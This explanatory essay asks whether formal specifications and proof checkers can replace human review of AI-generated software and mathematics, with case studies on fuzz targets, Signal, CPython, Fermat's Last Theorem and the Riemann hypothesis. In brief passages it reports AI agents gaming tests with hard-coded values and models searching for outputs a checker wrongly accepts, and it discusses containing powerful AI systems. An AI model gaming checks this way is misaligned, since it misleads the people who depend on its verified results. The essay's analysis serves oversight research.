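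Leonardo de Moura, who created the solver Z3 and the proof assistant Lean, is more concerned with who controls the checker. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026), he argues that a company that supplies both the AI and the verification has a conflict of interest. He wants the checker to be open source, outside any single vendor's control, and small enough for people to audit in full. Independent programmers should also write their own versions, as they already have for Lean. Lean (2026) lists proof-checking kernels written in C++, Rust and Lean itself, and anyone can submit another to the public site that hosts them.

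De Moura also suggests a shortcut, which is to use a simple, slow program that is obviously correct as the specification. The user and the AI write this program together, then the AI writes a fast version and proves that the two always give the same result, so people only have to read the simple one. For sorting, the simple program might repeatedly pick out the smallest remaining number, while the fast one divides the list among several processors. The shortcut fails when nobody can write even a slow program that is obviously correct, as with recognising a tumour in a scan.

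He also claims that "a proof cannot be gamed", unlike a set of tests. His example is a C compiler, written by AI agents, that passed its tests because it contained hard-coded values. A proof would rule that out because it has to cover every input. But it covers only what the specification states, as in the case of the sorting program that returns an empty list.

### When does checking cost less than reading?

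Suppose that a person needs r hours on average to read one output. Reading n outputs then takes n·r hours. The alternative takes S hours to write and test the specification, T hours to establish the trusted base, and an average of e hours per output for escalations:

```
reading:      n·r
checking:     S + T + n·e
break-even:   n = (S + T) / (r − e)
```

Suppose S + T is 400 hours and r is half an hour. If one output in twenty goes to a person, who spends an hour on it, e is 0.05 hours. The break-even point is then 400/0.45, or about 890 outputs. Reading 10,000 outputs would take 5,000 hours, while checking them would take 900, including S + T. The result depends heavily on these numbers, which are made up.

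The formula assumes the specification stays the same. If people have to revise it after every m outputs, and each revision takes U hours, the average time per output rises by U/m and the break-even point becomes (S + T)/(r − e − U/m). In the example, a 40-hour revision has to last for at least 89 outputs, or checking will never take less time overall than reading.

| Case | Break-even |
|---|---|
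| Original example | 890 outputs |
| One output in four goes to a person | 1,600 outputs |
| One output in two goes to a person | Never |
| 40-hour revision every 200 outputs | 1,600 outputs |
| 40-hour revision every 80 outputs | Never |
| Ten specifications share one trusted base (S = 100 each, T = 300) | 290 outputs for each specification |

Revising a specification can take more work than just rewriting a clause, because solver-based proofs are brittle. De Moura warns that even a logically equivalent rewording can break them. Changes in the surrounding software are less of a problem. Atlas Computing's *The Opportunity for AI and Formal Verification* points out that when one of a program's dependencies changes, an AI system could generate a new program from the old specification.

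The last row of the table reflects an argument by Dalrymple and colleagues. Developers have to repeat rigorous safety tests for each new AI system, which gives them a reason to cut corners. But they can reuse specifications and verification methods, so each further system takes much less work to check.

S is hard to estimate in practice. Hillel Wayne, who writes about formal methods, says a high-level specification can be orders of magnitude shorter than the code, but he also finds that going from 95% to 99% correct takes much more work than going from 85% to 95%. Proof costs also vary widely. Atlas Computing cites an estimate that verified code in one project cost about twice as much as comparable unverified code, far less than one would expect from seL4.

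The formula also wrongly treats reading and checking as equally good. A proof covers inputs that a reader would never think of, but a reader may notice a problem that the specification doesn't mention. If the specification lacks the clause that would rule out a fault, the checker will let that fault through in every output, whereas a reader who misses it once may catch it the next time.

When an output is too hard for anyone to judge, a specification helps only if it and the world model are easier to judge, regardless of how the hours compare. There is some reason to think they often are. Dalrymple and colleagues note that the rules of chess are simpler than a strategy for playing it well, and expect that a world model may likewise be easier to understand than the AI system acting in that world.

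### Why narrow domains?

The break-even formula favours domains in which an AI system produces many similar outputs under rules that rarely change. But the main reason to keep to narrow domains is that people can say precisely what they want there. Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who follows it, so the world model would have to be very detailed. The specification could instead forbid advice the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

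Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* agrees that the approach is unsuitable for chatbots. She thinks it works best where the science is solid, small disturbances don't grow chaotically, and little depends on what particular individuals do, for example in electrical grids and supply chains. Miyazono (2024), in *Atlas Computing updates*, likewise promises quantitative guarantees only for "scoped domains", as in other kinds of engineering. A bridge engineer certifies a bridge for a stated load without having to anticipate everything people might do on it.

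Zac Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop where the position paper took shape but doesn't believe its core claims. In a comment on Ammann's defence, he expresses frustration that advocates talk about well-understood, closed domains when arguing that the approach is feasible, but about current and near-future AI in general when arguing that it is important. He wants to see a demonstration. Another commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work would qualify.

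Ammann answers that each application may be narrow, but the same workflow could produce many of them, and securing critical infrastructure would by itself reduce the damage a hostile person or AI system could do. This is a reasonable case for the applications, but it doesn't resolve the objection to the larger claim, because an AI system doing open-ended work would still produce many outputs that no specification covers. The objection is weaker against the modest claim that specifications can replace reading outputs in some domains, which doesn't require the method to work for AI in general.

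The organisations behind the proposal have also changed their plans. ARIA originally hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers. Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes in its May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on this has become less likely. The programme is now concentrating on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. It has also moved £18 million from training specialised AI models to building tools, because general models improved faster than expected. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple named a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control as his leading idea for a demonstration. Miyazono's *Atlas Computing updates* (2026) reports that Atlas now focuses on creating new organisations to work on neglected AI risks, though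 it continues some work on formal methods.

### Why failures are often easier to specify

In Atlas, users specify baseline safety requirements, and the rest is optional. One advantage of starting with failures is that a failure specification can safely forbid too much. Omohundro gives the example of a machine that synthesises DNA. Working out which sequences are dangerous would take a lot of biology, but a biosafety board could approve a list of safe sequences, and the specification would forbid the machine from making anything else. The list would leave out many harmless sequences, which would inconvenience researchers but not make the machine less safe. A success specification has less room for error, because it accepts useless outputs if it is too weak and rejects good ones if it is too strict.

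An incomplete failure specification is also useful. A rule that a program must never open a network connection still rules out network connections if other rules are missing, whereas requiring a sorting program's output to be in order is almost worthless without also requiring it to be a rearrangement of the input. The same failure rule can apply to a sorting program, a tax calculator and a game, though each needs its own success specification. Reusing the rule spreads the effort S over more outputs.

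Users are also more likely to notice when an output fails to do what they wanted than when it allows something they didn't want. In the hospital, a doctor who can't open a record will complain within minutes, but nobody may notice for months that a former employee can still open it. If people can specify only one kind of failure, it makes sense to choose the one they wouldn't otherwise see.

However, an AI system can often meet a failure specification by doing nothing. For example, a rule set that refuses every request satisfies the hospital's failure clause. Ammann's defence therefore treats safety and performance as separate parts of a "reach-avoid problem", in which the system must reach a goal without entering any forbidden state. Some failures are also very hard to specify. The goal of sorting can be specified in two lines, but "never harm a person" has no agreed formal definition.

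### How does this compare with training a model to behave well?

Developers mostly try to make AI systems safe by training them. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, for example, a model learns to follow written principles. Atlas Computing compares the people who write these principles to legislators, and says the principles are so nuanced and subjective that it takes a language model to apply them and judge whether an output complies. Atlas would add a smaller set of objective rules that a conventional program can enforce.

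Training affects everything a model does, including conversations for which nobody could write a formal specification, but it doesn't guarantee how the model will behave. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Even if developers describe the goals correctly, a model may not learn them in training.

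An external check works regardless of the model's goals, provided the trusted base is sound. Ammann's defence describes the approach as a way to contain a powerful AI system and still get useful results from it, without trying to change its goals. But the check enforces only what the specification states. For example, a hospital might promise a patient that one particular colleague will never see her record, but nobody adds this to the specification. A well-trained model might detect the promise in the patient's file, but the checker would still accept rules that break it.

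The two methods miss different things, so Atlas calls them complementary, and Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a portfolio of safety methods, including ones that take few resources, such as testing. But as with AI reviewers, a second layer adds little if it fails in the same cases as the first. If a model searches for outputs that the checker will accept, most of what it produces could be forbidden outputs that the checker misses.

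The check is also of little use without a cooperative model. Ammann writes that the programme doesn't require blind trust in AI systems, but that how much they can help still depends on how reliable and well aligned they are. If a model is uncooperative, the checker can reject every bad proof it produces, but the hospital still won't have its new rules.

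## How well does it work for software?

Whether checking takes less work than reading depends largely on how much work the proofs take, and for decades they took a great deal. The usual example is seL4, an operating-system kernel that took 20 person-years. Assuming 220 working days a year, the team spent about half a day on each of the 8,700 lines of code and wrote 23 lines of proof for each line.

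AI has, in stages, reduced the work needed to prove software correct. When Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code was new, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reported that it could complete many complex proof steps but still needed a person as its "project manager". Category Labs, which develops blockchain software, spent four person-weeks in July 2025 proving by hand that any transaction its design accepts can pay its fees. It would not be surprised if agents could now do more than 95% of that proof. Lean describes a proof about the part of the Move programming language's compiler that rejects unsafe uses of memory. The proof took 27 working days with AI, compared with an estimated five to six months without it. Each proof was done only once, so both comparisons rely on guesses about how long the other method would take, but they suggest that AI cuts the work at least fourfold.

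In late 2026, two larger projects had AI agents write millions of lines of proof about software that people already use.

### Turning a test into a specification

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with Theorem, a formal-methods company. The team took its targets from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continually fuzzes open-source libraries. Developers had already written small test programs for these libraries. Each program has an entry point, a function that passes the bytes it receives to the library. A fuzzer calls this function repeatedly with different bytes and reports any input that makes the program fail.

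A test like this already contains most of a specification, because it fixes which code to run, what the input may be and what counts as a failure. The team only had to replace the inputs that a fuzzer happens to try with all inputs up to a certain size:

```
test:           for each input d that the fuzzer tries:
                    run(program, d) exits normally

specification:  ∀ d:  size(d) < 64 MB  →  run(program, d) exits normally
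```

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), a normal exit means no crash, no memory-safety error and no failed assertion. This is a failure specification, and the size limit is its precondition. The same specification works for every library, so people don't have to write a new one each time, which removes most of S in the break-even formula.

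A fuzzer can try only a tiny fraction of the inputs below 64 MB. Fuzzers don't search blindly, since they keep inputs that reach new parts of the program and then vary those. But they can still miss a failure that depends on a rare value. Here is an invented example, a program that reads a message whose first four bytes give the length of the rest:

```
parse(data, size):
    if size < 4 then reject
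    n := the first four bytes of data, read as a number
    if n + 4 > size then reject
    copy n bytes, starting at data[4]
```

The second test is supposed to reject messages that are shorter than their stated length. Suppose, however, that the computer calculates n + 4 in 32 bits, so that the result wraps around to zero after 4,294,967,295. If n is 4,294,967,295, then n + 4 comes out as 3. The program accepts the message and tries to copy four gigabytes from a message that may be only a few bytes long. Only four of the 4.3 billion possible values of n have this effect, so a random choice would hit one of them about once in a billion tries. (Real fuzzers deliberately try extreme numbers and would probably find this bug. They have more trouble when a failure needs several unusual values at once.)

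Anyone who tries to prove that the program meets the specification will find the bug, even without looking for it. The copy is safe only if n + 4 ≤ size in ordinary arithmetic, but the test establishes this only for the wrapped result. The proof therefore also has to show that n + 4 never wraps, which is impossible because it does wrap for those four values of n. Testing whether n > size − 4 instead fixes the bug. This subtraction can't wrap, because the program has already rejected messages shorter than four bytes, so the proof succeeds.

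### What Claude proved

Claude wrote the proofs for the proof assistant Rocq, whose kernel checked them. In a few weeks, the project proved the property for 239 entry points in 123 libraries. These figures include only the successes. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is also publishing specifications for targets that Claude could not prove, which other people can attempt.

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines. The proof for a compiled program with 18,000 machine instructions is about 600,000 lines long, or about 33 lines per instruction. At the seL4 team's pace of about 10,000 lines of proof per person-year, 180 million lines would have taken 18,000 person-years.

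This comparison exaggerates the progress. Proofs about machine instructions contain many small, repetitive steps, and an AI has little reason to keep them short. More importantly, seL4's proof is much stronger. It shows that the kernel does what its specification describes, whereas Claude's proofs mostly show that programs don't crash. A fairer conclusion is that a modest guarantee that used to be impractical for ordinary libraries is now practical for at least some of them.

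Longer proofs still cost more to generate, because AI companies usually charge by the token, the unit of text that a language model reads and writes. If a line averages ten tokens, which is a guess, a finished proof of 600,000 lines is 6 million tokens. Failed attempts would add to this total, and scripts that generate the repetitive parts would reduce it. But nobody has to read the proofs. People who rely on them need to examine only the test programs and the trusted base, most of which is the same for all 239 entry points.

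### Bugs found along the way

When a proof attempt failed in this project, it was often because the statement was false rather than because the prover wasn't good enough. OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files, and some were logic errors. Anthropic says some of the bugs had gone undetected for years.

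These libraries were already in Google's fuzzing programme, so the results are good evidence that the project found faults that heavy testing misses. They are weaker evidence that the proofs exposed those faults, because Claude has to study a program closely to prove anything about it and might have noticed some of the same bugs just by reading the code. Outside firms have confirmed about 6,000 flaws that Claude found in its search for vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's public ledger. A fair comparison would give Claude the same budget to hunt for bugs without writing proofs, then count what each approach found.

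Unlike searching for bugs, a finished proof shows when to stop looking for failures of the specified kind.

Where Claude had to patch a library first, the proof applies to the patched version. Users benefit only after the maintainers accept the patch and release it, which can take a long time when maintainers have thousands of reports waiting. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for targets that needed no changes. Publishing the others too early could direct attackers to flaws that are still unpatched.

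### Why check compiled code?

People write programs in languages such as C or Rust, and a compiler translates them into machine instructions. A proof can be about either version. Anthropic and Theorem chose the machine-instruction version, for a processor design called RISC-V.

In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) gives three advantages of proving properties of the compiled program instead of its source code. The proof doesn't rely on the compiler being correct. The method works for any programming language, including code written directly as machine instructions. The model can also be simpler, because it only has to describe what each instruction does.

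Andrews and Zhang (2026) used the other approach in *Formalizing CPython*. CPython is the program that runs almost all Python code. They had Claude Opus 5.5 copy its functions into Lean line by line, test each copy against the real Python on tens of thousands of inputs, and then prove theorems about the copy. A second agent had to approve each function. So far 4,071 functions have passed, and the project covers 16% of CPython. It has produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that can crash Python or corrupt its memory.

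The copies are much easier to follow than machine code. For example, the Lean version of a function that calculates a range's length looks almost the same as the original, except that it spells out how C's arithmetic wraps around. But the theorems are about the copy, and only the tests and the second agent provide evidence that it matches the program people run. If Claude misread a line of C and no test input exposed the mistake, the proof could be correct even though the original function was faulty.

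But a proof about compiled code covers only one particular file. A different compiler, or even a different setting, produces different instructions and needs a new proof. Few people also run these libraries on RISC-V. Leip quotes Anthropic and Theorem acknowledging that most people use x86 or ARM processors and a different version of the C library, the standard code that nearly every C program depends on. The project used a small version called musl, whereas most Linux systems use glibc.

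Proofs are much harder for x86 and glibc than for RISC-V and musl. Leip compares the two libraries' functions for testing whether two pieces of text are equal. In musl, compiled for RISC-V, the function has 14 instructions and 4 jumps. The version glibc selected for his x86 processor has 316 instructions and 45 jumps. Before a simple program reaches its own first line, glibc on x86 runs about ten times as many distinct instructions as musl on RISC-V.

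The security firm Zellic and its partner V12 have nevertheless proved a security property for a complete x86 program with glibc, from when Linux starts it until it exits. Leip believes this is the first published proof of its kind. The proof depends on narrow assumptions, such as that the processor is the exact model in the team's test machine and that Linux never refuses a request for memory. The program may also crash while glibc is starting up, though the theorem limits what it can do in that case. So the obstacle seems to be effort rather than principle, but Claude's 239 proofs don't carry over to x86 as they stand.

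The guarantee from Anthropic and Theorem therefore leaves out quite a lot:

- **Other processors.** A library that is safe on RISC-V could still fail on x86 or ARM, where the compiler produces different instructions and the C library runs different code.
- **Threads.** The model assumes that a program does one thing at a time. Many serious bugs occur only when two threads change the same data.
- **Dynamic linking.** The proofs cover programs that contain all their code in one file. Most real programs load shared libraries when they start.
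- **The rest of the library.** A proof covers the functions that an entry point calls, used in the way it calls them. Another program may call the same functions in a different order or call ones that no test reaches.
- **Large inputs and other memory limits.** The inputs have to be under 64 MB, and the model gives each program a fixed amount of memory.
- **Faulty hardware.** The model describes a processor that always works correctly.
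- **Wrong results.** A program can exit normally after doing the wrong thing, unless the test contains an assertion that detects it.

### Signal's encryption

A messaging app can run without crashing and still fail to keep messages private, for example if it encrypts every message with the same publicly known key. Google DeepMind's project on Signal, whose protocol encrypts messages so that only the people in a conversation can read them, therefore needed a much more demanding specification than one that only rules out crashes.

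According to Lean, its developers, Signal and the Beneficial AI Foundation had already set out to verify Signal's protocol and its Rust source code in a joint project called Signal Shot. DeepMind worked on the compiled program instead. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that DeepMind's AlphaProof Code agents wrote more than three million lines of Lean proof covering Signal's core cryptographic protections down to machine instructions.

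The agents did not choose what security means. Newzroom dot Africa's *AI agents produced machine-checked proofs that Signal's encryption code meets its security* (2026) explains that they proved properties that the team had specified. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), there are four main properties, which in plain terms are:

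- **Confidentiality:** an attacker who controls the network can't read the messages.
- **Authenticity:** the attacker can't pass off a forged message as coming from someone in the conversation.
- **Forward secrecy:** if the attacker steals today's keys, older messages stay secret.
- **Post-compromise security:** after such a theft, the conversation becomes secret again once the two phones have exchanged fresh keys.

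All four are failure specifications, since each describes something an attacker must never achieve. They are harder to state than "cannot crash" because they must also describe what the attacker can see, send and steal. A mistake in that description could make the theorem much weaker than it sounds.

The project used two ways of describing the attacker. A computational proof treats the attacker as a program with limited computing power and puts an upper bound on its chance of success. Typically the bound looks like this:

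```
chance of breaking the protocol  ≤  n₁ × ε₁ + n₂ × ε₂ + …
```

Here each ε is the attacker's chance of breaking one use of a basic building block, such as a cipher, and each n is the number of uses. For confidentiality, "chance" means the improvement over guessing. If there are a billion uses and each ε is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the bound is about 2⁻⁷⁰, which is negligible. Cryptographers assume the ε's are small because nobody has found a good attack, but the proof doesn't show this. If somebody finds such an attack, the theorem will still be true, but the bound may be too large to guarantee security.

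A symbolic proof makes the simpler assumption that encryption is perfect. The attacker can intercept, alter and resend messages but can read an encrypted one only with the right key. Such proofs are good for finding mistakes in the order or content of messages, but they don't cover weaknesses in the cipher itself.

The difference affects what Signal's users can conclude about their protection against quantum computers, which could break some of the encryption in use today. The computational proofs cover the four properties against attackers with ordinary computers. Against attackers with a future quantum computer, the project has only a symbolic proof that the handshake, in which two phones agree on their first shared secret, stays secret.

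### How much did people still have to read?

The work took four weeks, and the agents marked about 1% of the codebase for closer human review. If that 1% really contains the parts that need a person's judgement, people would have far less code to review closely. It would also help reviewers elsewhere, who report that they often don't know which code needs scrutiny. However, Lean's kernel checks proofs and doesn't check how the agents chose which code to mark, so they could have missed code that needs human review.

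People also have to trust about 26,000 lines that the kernel takes as given. These contain the security specification and a description of what each machine instruction does on AArch64, the 64-bit ARM design found in most phones. At 200 lines an hour, a person could read them in 130 hours, while three million lines of proof would take 15,000. (EconoTimes gives a higher total from the project's paper, about 6.5 million lines, which would make the contrast sharper.)

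That is a good ratio of proof to specification, but a 26,000-line specification is much longer than the two-line one for sorting, and could be longer than the code of a small program. The effort makes sense if many projects share it. The description of the processor isn't specific to Signal, so anyone who verifies another program for the same kind of chip can reuse it, and errors in it are more likely to be found as more people do.

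DeepMind also tested whether the specification could distinguish good code from bad. The team took two bugs that Signal had fixed and put them back into test versions of the program. For each version, the agents produced a machine-checked proof that the code violated one of the symbolic security theorems.

Proving that a theorem is false for the faulty versions is more informative than failing to prove them secure, because a proof attempt might have failed only because the proof was too difficult. The test also shows that the theorems constrain the code, since a specification that accepted every program could not have rejected these two versions. But two is a small sample, and the team knew about both bugs beforehand. A stricter test would have outsiders plant bugs without telling the team what or where they were.

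Signal's chief technology officer, Ehren Kret, said the work increased his confidence in the privacy that Signal's code provides. The proofs don't cover everything that privacy depends on, though:

- **The rest of Signal.** The team verified a small command-line program that uses libsignal, Signal's main library. It covers setting up a conversation between two people and exchanging messages. It doesn't cover the whole library, group chats or the app that people have on their phones.
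- **Key generation.** The proofs take the keys as given. If a phone produced predictable keys, an attacker could work them out and read everything.
- **Other processors.** The proofs cover an AArch64 program, so they don't apply to Signal on a computer with an x86 processor.
- **The strength of the cryptography.** The proofs assume that the building blocks are secure, as the formula shows.

DeepMind has released the proof files, so other researchers can rerun the checks and look for gaps in the specification. Because the result relies on 26,000 trusted lines, this chance for independent review is more valuable than the company's own assurance.

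### "Cannot crash" and "does what it should"

Many of the bugs that matter most to users don't cause crashes. For example, a hospital's software may show a nurse the wrong patient's record without crashing or slowing down. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes such logic bugs as conflicts with the implicit rules of how a program should work, and explains that they rarely trigger the failures automated tools detect. For the same reason, a proof that a program cannot crash usually does not rule them out.

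The exception is a test with an assertion. Suppose the entry point compresses its input, decompresses the result and asserts that the output matches the original input. Proving that this assertion never fails shows that compression loses no data, so the failure specification includes a success specification. How much the 239 proofs establish therefore depends on what each library's developers asserted.

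Success specifications are possible for whole programs, too. lean-zip, the file-compression program in which a fuzzer found faults outside the verified code, comes with a theorem that kirancodes quotes. Simplified, it is:

```
∀ data:  size(data) < 1 GB  →  decompress(compress(data)) = data
```

The theorem covers only files that lean-zip's own compressor produced. An attacker would send a different kind of file, such as the 156-byte one that caused a memory overflow in Lean's runtime. The theorem also doesn't require the compressed file to be smaller than the original.

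Anthropic and Theorem produced two results of this kind alongside their main one. According to OpenNET, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a common compression format, follows the format's published standard, RFC 1950. The standard is a better specification than the lean-zip theorem in one important way, because it rules out private formats that other programs could not read. Two functions that scramble and unscramble data in such a format would satisfy the lean-zip theorem.

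Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language, in Rust, and proved that it follows a formal description of how CPython behaves. The team then ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both the new interpreter and CPython. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the roughly 850 programs on which they differed were known edge cases. Differences are possible because the proof covers only whether the interpreter follows the description, which doesn't match CPython perfectly. Testing was still necessary because only it could reveal that mismatch.

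One way to see how much a specification demands is to look for a useless program that would also meet it:

| Result | Kind of specification | A useless program that would also pass |
|---|---|---|
| 239 entry points exit normally | Failure, apart from some assertions | One that rejects every input |
| Signal's four security properties | Failure | One that never sends or accepts a message |
| lean-zip restores what it compressed | Success | A pair of functions that return every file unchanged |
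| Linux's zlib code follows the standard | Success | A compressor that never makes a file smaller |
| The interpreter follows the description of CPython | Success | One that gives correct results but takes years |

None of the real programs is like this, because people wrote most of them to be useful long before anyone tried to verify them. Code that an AI writes from scratch to satisfy a specification lacks that safeguard.

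Verifying existing software and finding bugs in it are thus favourable cases for the method. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses a post by Boris Cherny, who asked Claude to formalise the code of one of Anthropic's own software packages. A couple of short prompts led to 16 pull requests with fixes. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real and that the method is excellent for finding them. But they argue that such a run doesn't establish whether the code is correct, since the model chose what to describe and what to prove. They expect specification and modelling to be the hard part as proofs become easier to produce. Their company, Runtime Verification, sells expertise in specification and modelling, but the two late-2026 projects support their view. The success specifications came from a published standard and from a program whose behaviour anyone can test,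 and Signal's security properties build on definitions that cryptographers have refined for decades. A company's billing system or a hospital's appointment software usually has no comparable source for its specification.

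## How well does it work for mathematics?

Mathematicians usually already have a specification, because the statement of a theorem specifies what a proof must establish. The statement is usually far shorter than the proof. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, but its first correct proof ran to 129 pages. Mathematicians also agree on what most of their terms mean, such as "prime number", whereas two hospitals might define a patient's care team differently.

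The trusted base is also smaller. Checking a theorem about whole numbers still requires trusting the definitions and the prover, but not a description of a processor, an operating system or an attacker.

### What a person has to read

Here is a short theorem, adapted from an example on Lean's website:

```
def IsPrime (p : Nat) := 1 < p ∧ ∀ d, 1 < d → d < p → ¬ d ∣ p

theorem exists_prime_factor : ∀ n, 1 < n → ∃ p, IsPrime p ∧ p ∣ n := by
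  (seven lines of proof)
```

In words, a number is prime if it is greater than 1 and no number strictly between 1 and itself divides it. The theorem is that every number greater than 1 has a prime factor.

To know what this proves, a person has to read the definition as carefully as the statement. If the definition began with 0 < p instead of 1 < p, the number 1 would count as prime, since there are no numbers strictly between 1 and 1. The theorem would then be trivial, because 1 divides everything. Its text would look the same, and Lean would accept a proof that used p = 1 every time.

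A person also has to check the axioms, the statements that the proof assumes. Lean allows users to add their own, including false ones, so this compiles:

```
axiom shortcut : FermatLastTheorem
theorem fermat : FermatLastTheorem := shortcut
```

The command "#print axioms fermat" exposes the trick by listing every axiom the proof depends on, including "shortcut". If the author skipped a step, the list includes "sorryAx". According to the Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a complete proof should use no axioms beyond the three standard ones. The three are, roughly, that equivalent statements are equal, that one can choose an element from any non-empty collection, and that related objects become equal when grouped into classes.

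Nobody has to read the seven-line proof, because "only its existence matters" once the statement is correct (Langley 2026, *We have proof automation now*). Langley mentions two complications. People may have to repair a proof after the code it describes changes, and a very complicated proof can use up a computer's memory. The first is less of a problem in mathematics, because the statement of a theorem such as Fermat's Last Theorem does not change. But new versions of Lean can break old proofs, so a project has to record which version it uses.

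### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. People had long produced wrong proofs of it, including 621 in the first year after a large prize was announced in 1908. Andrew Wiles presented his proof in June 1993, but two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap. Wiles took about a year to get around it, with help from his former student Richard Taylor.

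In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. Dozens of Claude agents wrote it in 11 days, with only occasional high-level instructions from a researcher, such as which part to finish soon. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times as many as Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics. It uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and the comparator tool confirmed that it proves the theorem as stated in Mathlib.

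The agents followed an existing argument, a simplified version of Wiles's proof, and filled in every step that human authors leave out. A community project led by Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had been working towards the same goal since 2024, and people expected it to take years.

Claude's first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that maintains a map of theorem statements and their dependencies, and keeps the statements in separate files from the proofs. An agent could then build on another agent's theorem after reading only its statement. The final proof contains 29,500 intermediate theorems, averaging about 440 lines each.

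Most of the computing went into finding the proof. The agents produced about six billion tokens for a proof of 13 million lines, or roughly 460 tokens per line. If a line averages ten tokens, the proof makes up about 2% of that output. Checking it still takes a large computer. Buzzard's own machine ran out of memory, and he declined to make any claims about the proof until Anthropic lent him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

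### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which mathematicians use to study how the prime numbers are distributed. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had produced with Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper for people to read. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. At 50 pages a day, one person would take almost 14 years to read them.

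It took a day to establish that Claude's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies both the statement and the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported file, and several checkers had accepted it. According to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026), Andrew Sutherland, the MIT mathematician who ran most of the checks, is more confident in this proof than in any other he has encountered, "even though I have no understanding of the proof, and nobody does".

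This confidence depends on the statement. It was in Mathlib long before the proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit Alpöge's argument. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll describe it in their July 2025 paper, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. They also proved several known facts about their definition of the zeta function, such as that ζ(2) = π²/6 and that Euler's product formula holds. If the definition were faulty, at least one of these proofs would probably have failed.

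On the day Alpöge released his proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written for human readers. Torres notes that readers using AI models reported problems in the draft within hours. They found these only because somebody looked in the right places. If nobody had found a problem, mathematicians would still have had to decide how carefully others had read the draft.

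### A correct proof of the wrong statement

A proof checker establishes that a proof matches its formal statement. It can't establish that the formal statement matches the theorem people have in mind. Buzzard gives a one-line example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog about Lean. It is essentially this:

```
∀ n a b c : ℕ,  3 ≤ n → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but it is false, since Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The mistake is fairly harmless because nobody can prove a false statement in a sound system, and anyone who tries will eventually notice the problem.

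A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous. Compare these two, in which a, b and c are positive:

```
intended:  ∀ n ≥ 3:  ∀ a, b, c:  aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ
weakened:  ∃ n ≥ 3:  ∀ a, b, c:  aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ
```

The two statements of Fermat's Last Theorem differ in one symbol, but the second only requires the theorem to hold for one exponent. Fermat proved the case n = 4 in the 17th century, which is enough to prove the weakened statement. Other common ways to weaken a theorem are to leave out one of its parts, add an assumption or cover only some values of a parameter.

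In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced new results by an internal model. The release contained 722 papers on 372 problems, and many of the papers came with Lean code. OpenAI withdrew three of the papers within a day, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported. Buzzard attributes the withdrawals to a sign error and notes that none of the three had Lean code.

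But papers with Lean code didn't always have a formal proof of their main result. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) warned in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Buzzard reported in November that the code for around 38 of 290 theorems, or 13%, did not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, in all dimensions. The headline theorem in its Lean code is instead Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard considers impressive but not the main result.

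He doesn't explain how he arrived at the figure of 38. But anyone who knows both Lean and the subject can repeat the comparison by finding the headline theorem in the code and looking for it in the paper. The mismatches remained when he wrote, five weeks after the release. OpenAI could correct them by finishing the formal proofs or by labelling each file with the result it covers. Its release includes a protocol for revising papers.

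OpenAI never said that the code covered the main theorems, so these 38 cases are not false claims, and they are not failures of Lean either. Buzzard's impression is that the company published before some of the formal proofs were finished. But a reader who sees Lean code attached to a paper may wrongly assume that a computer has checked the main theorem.

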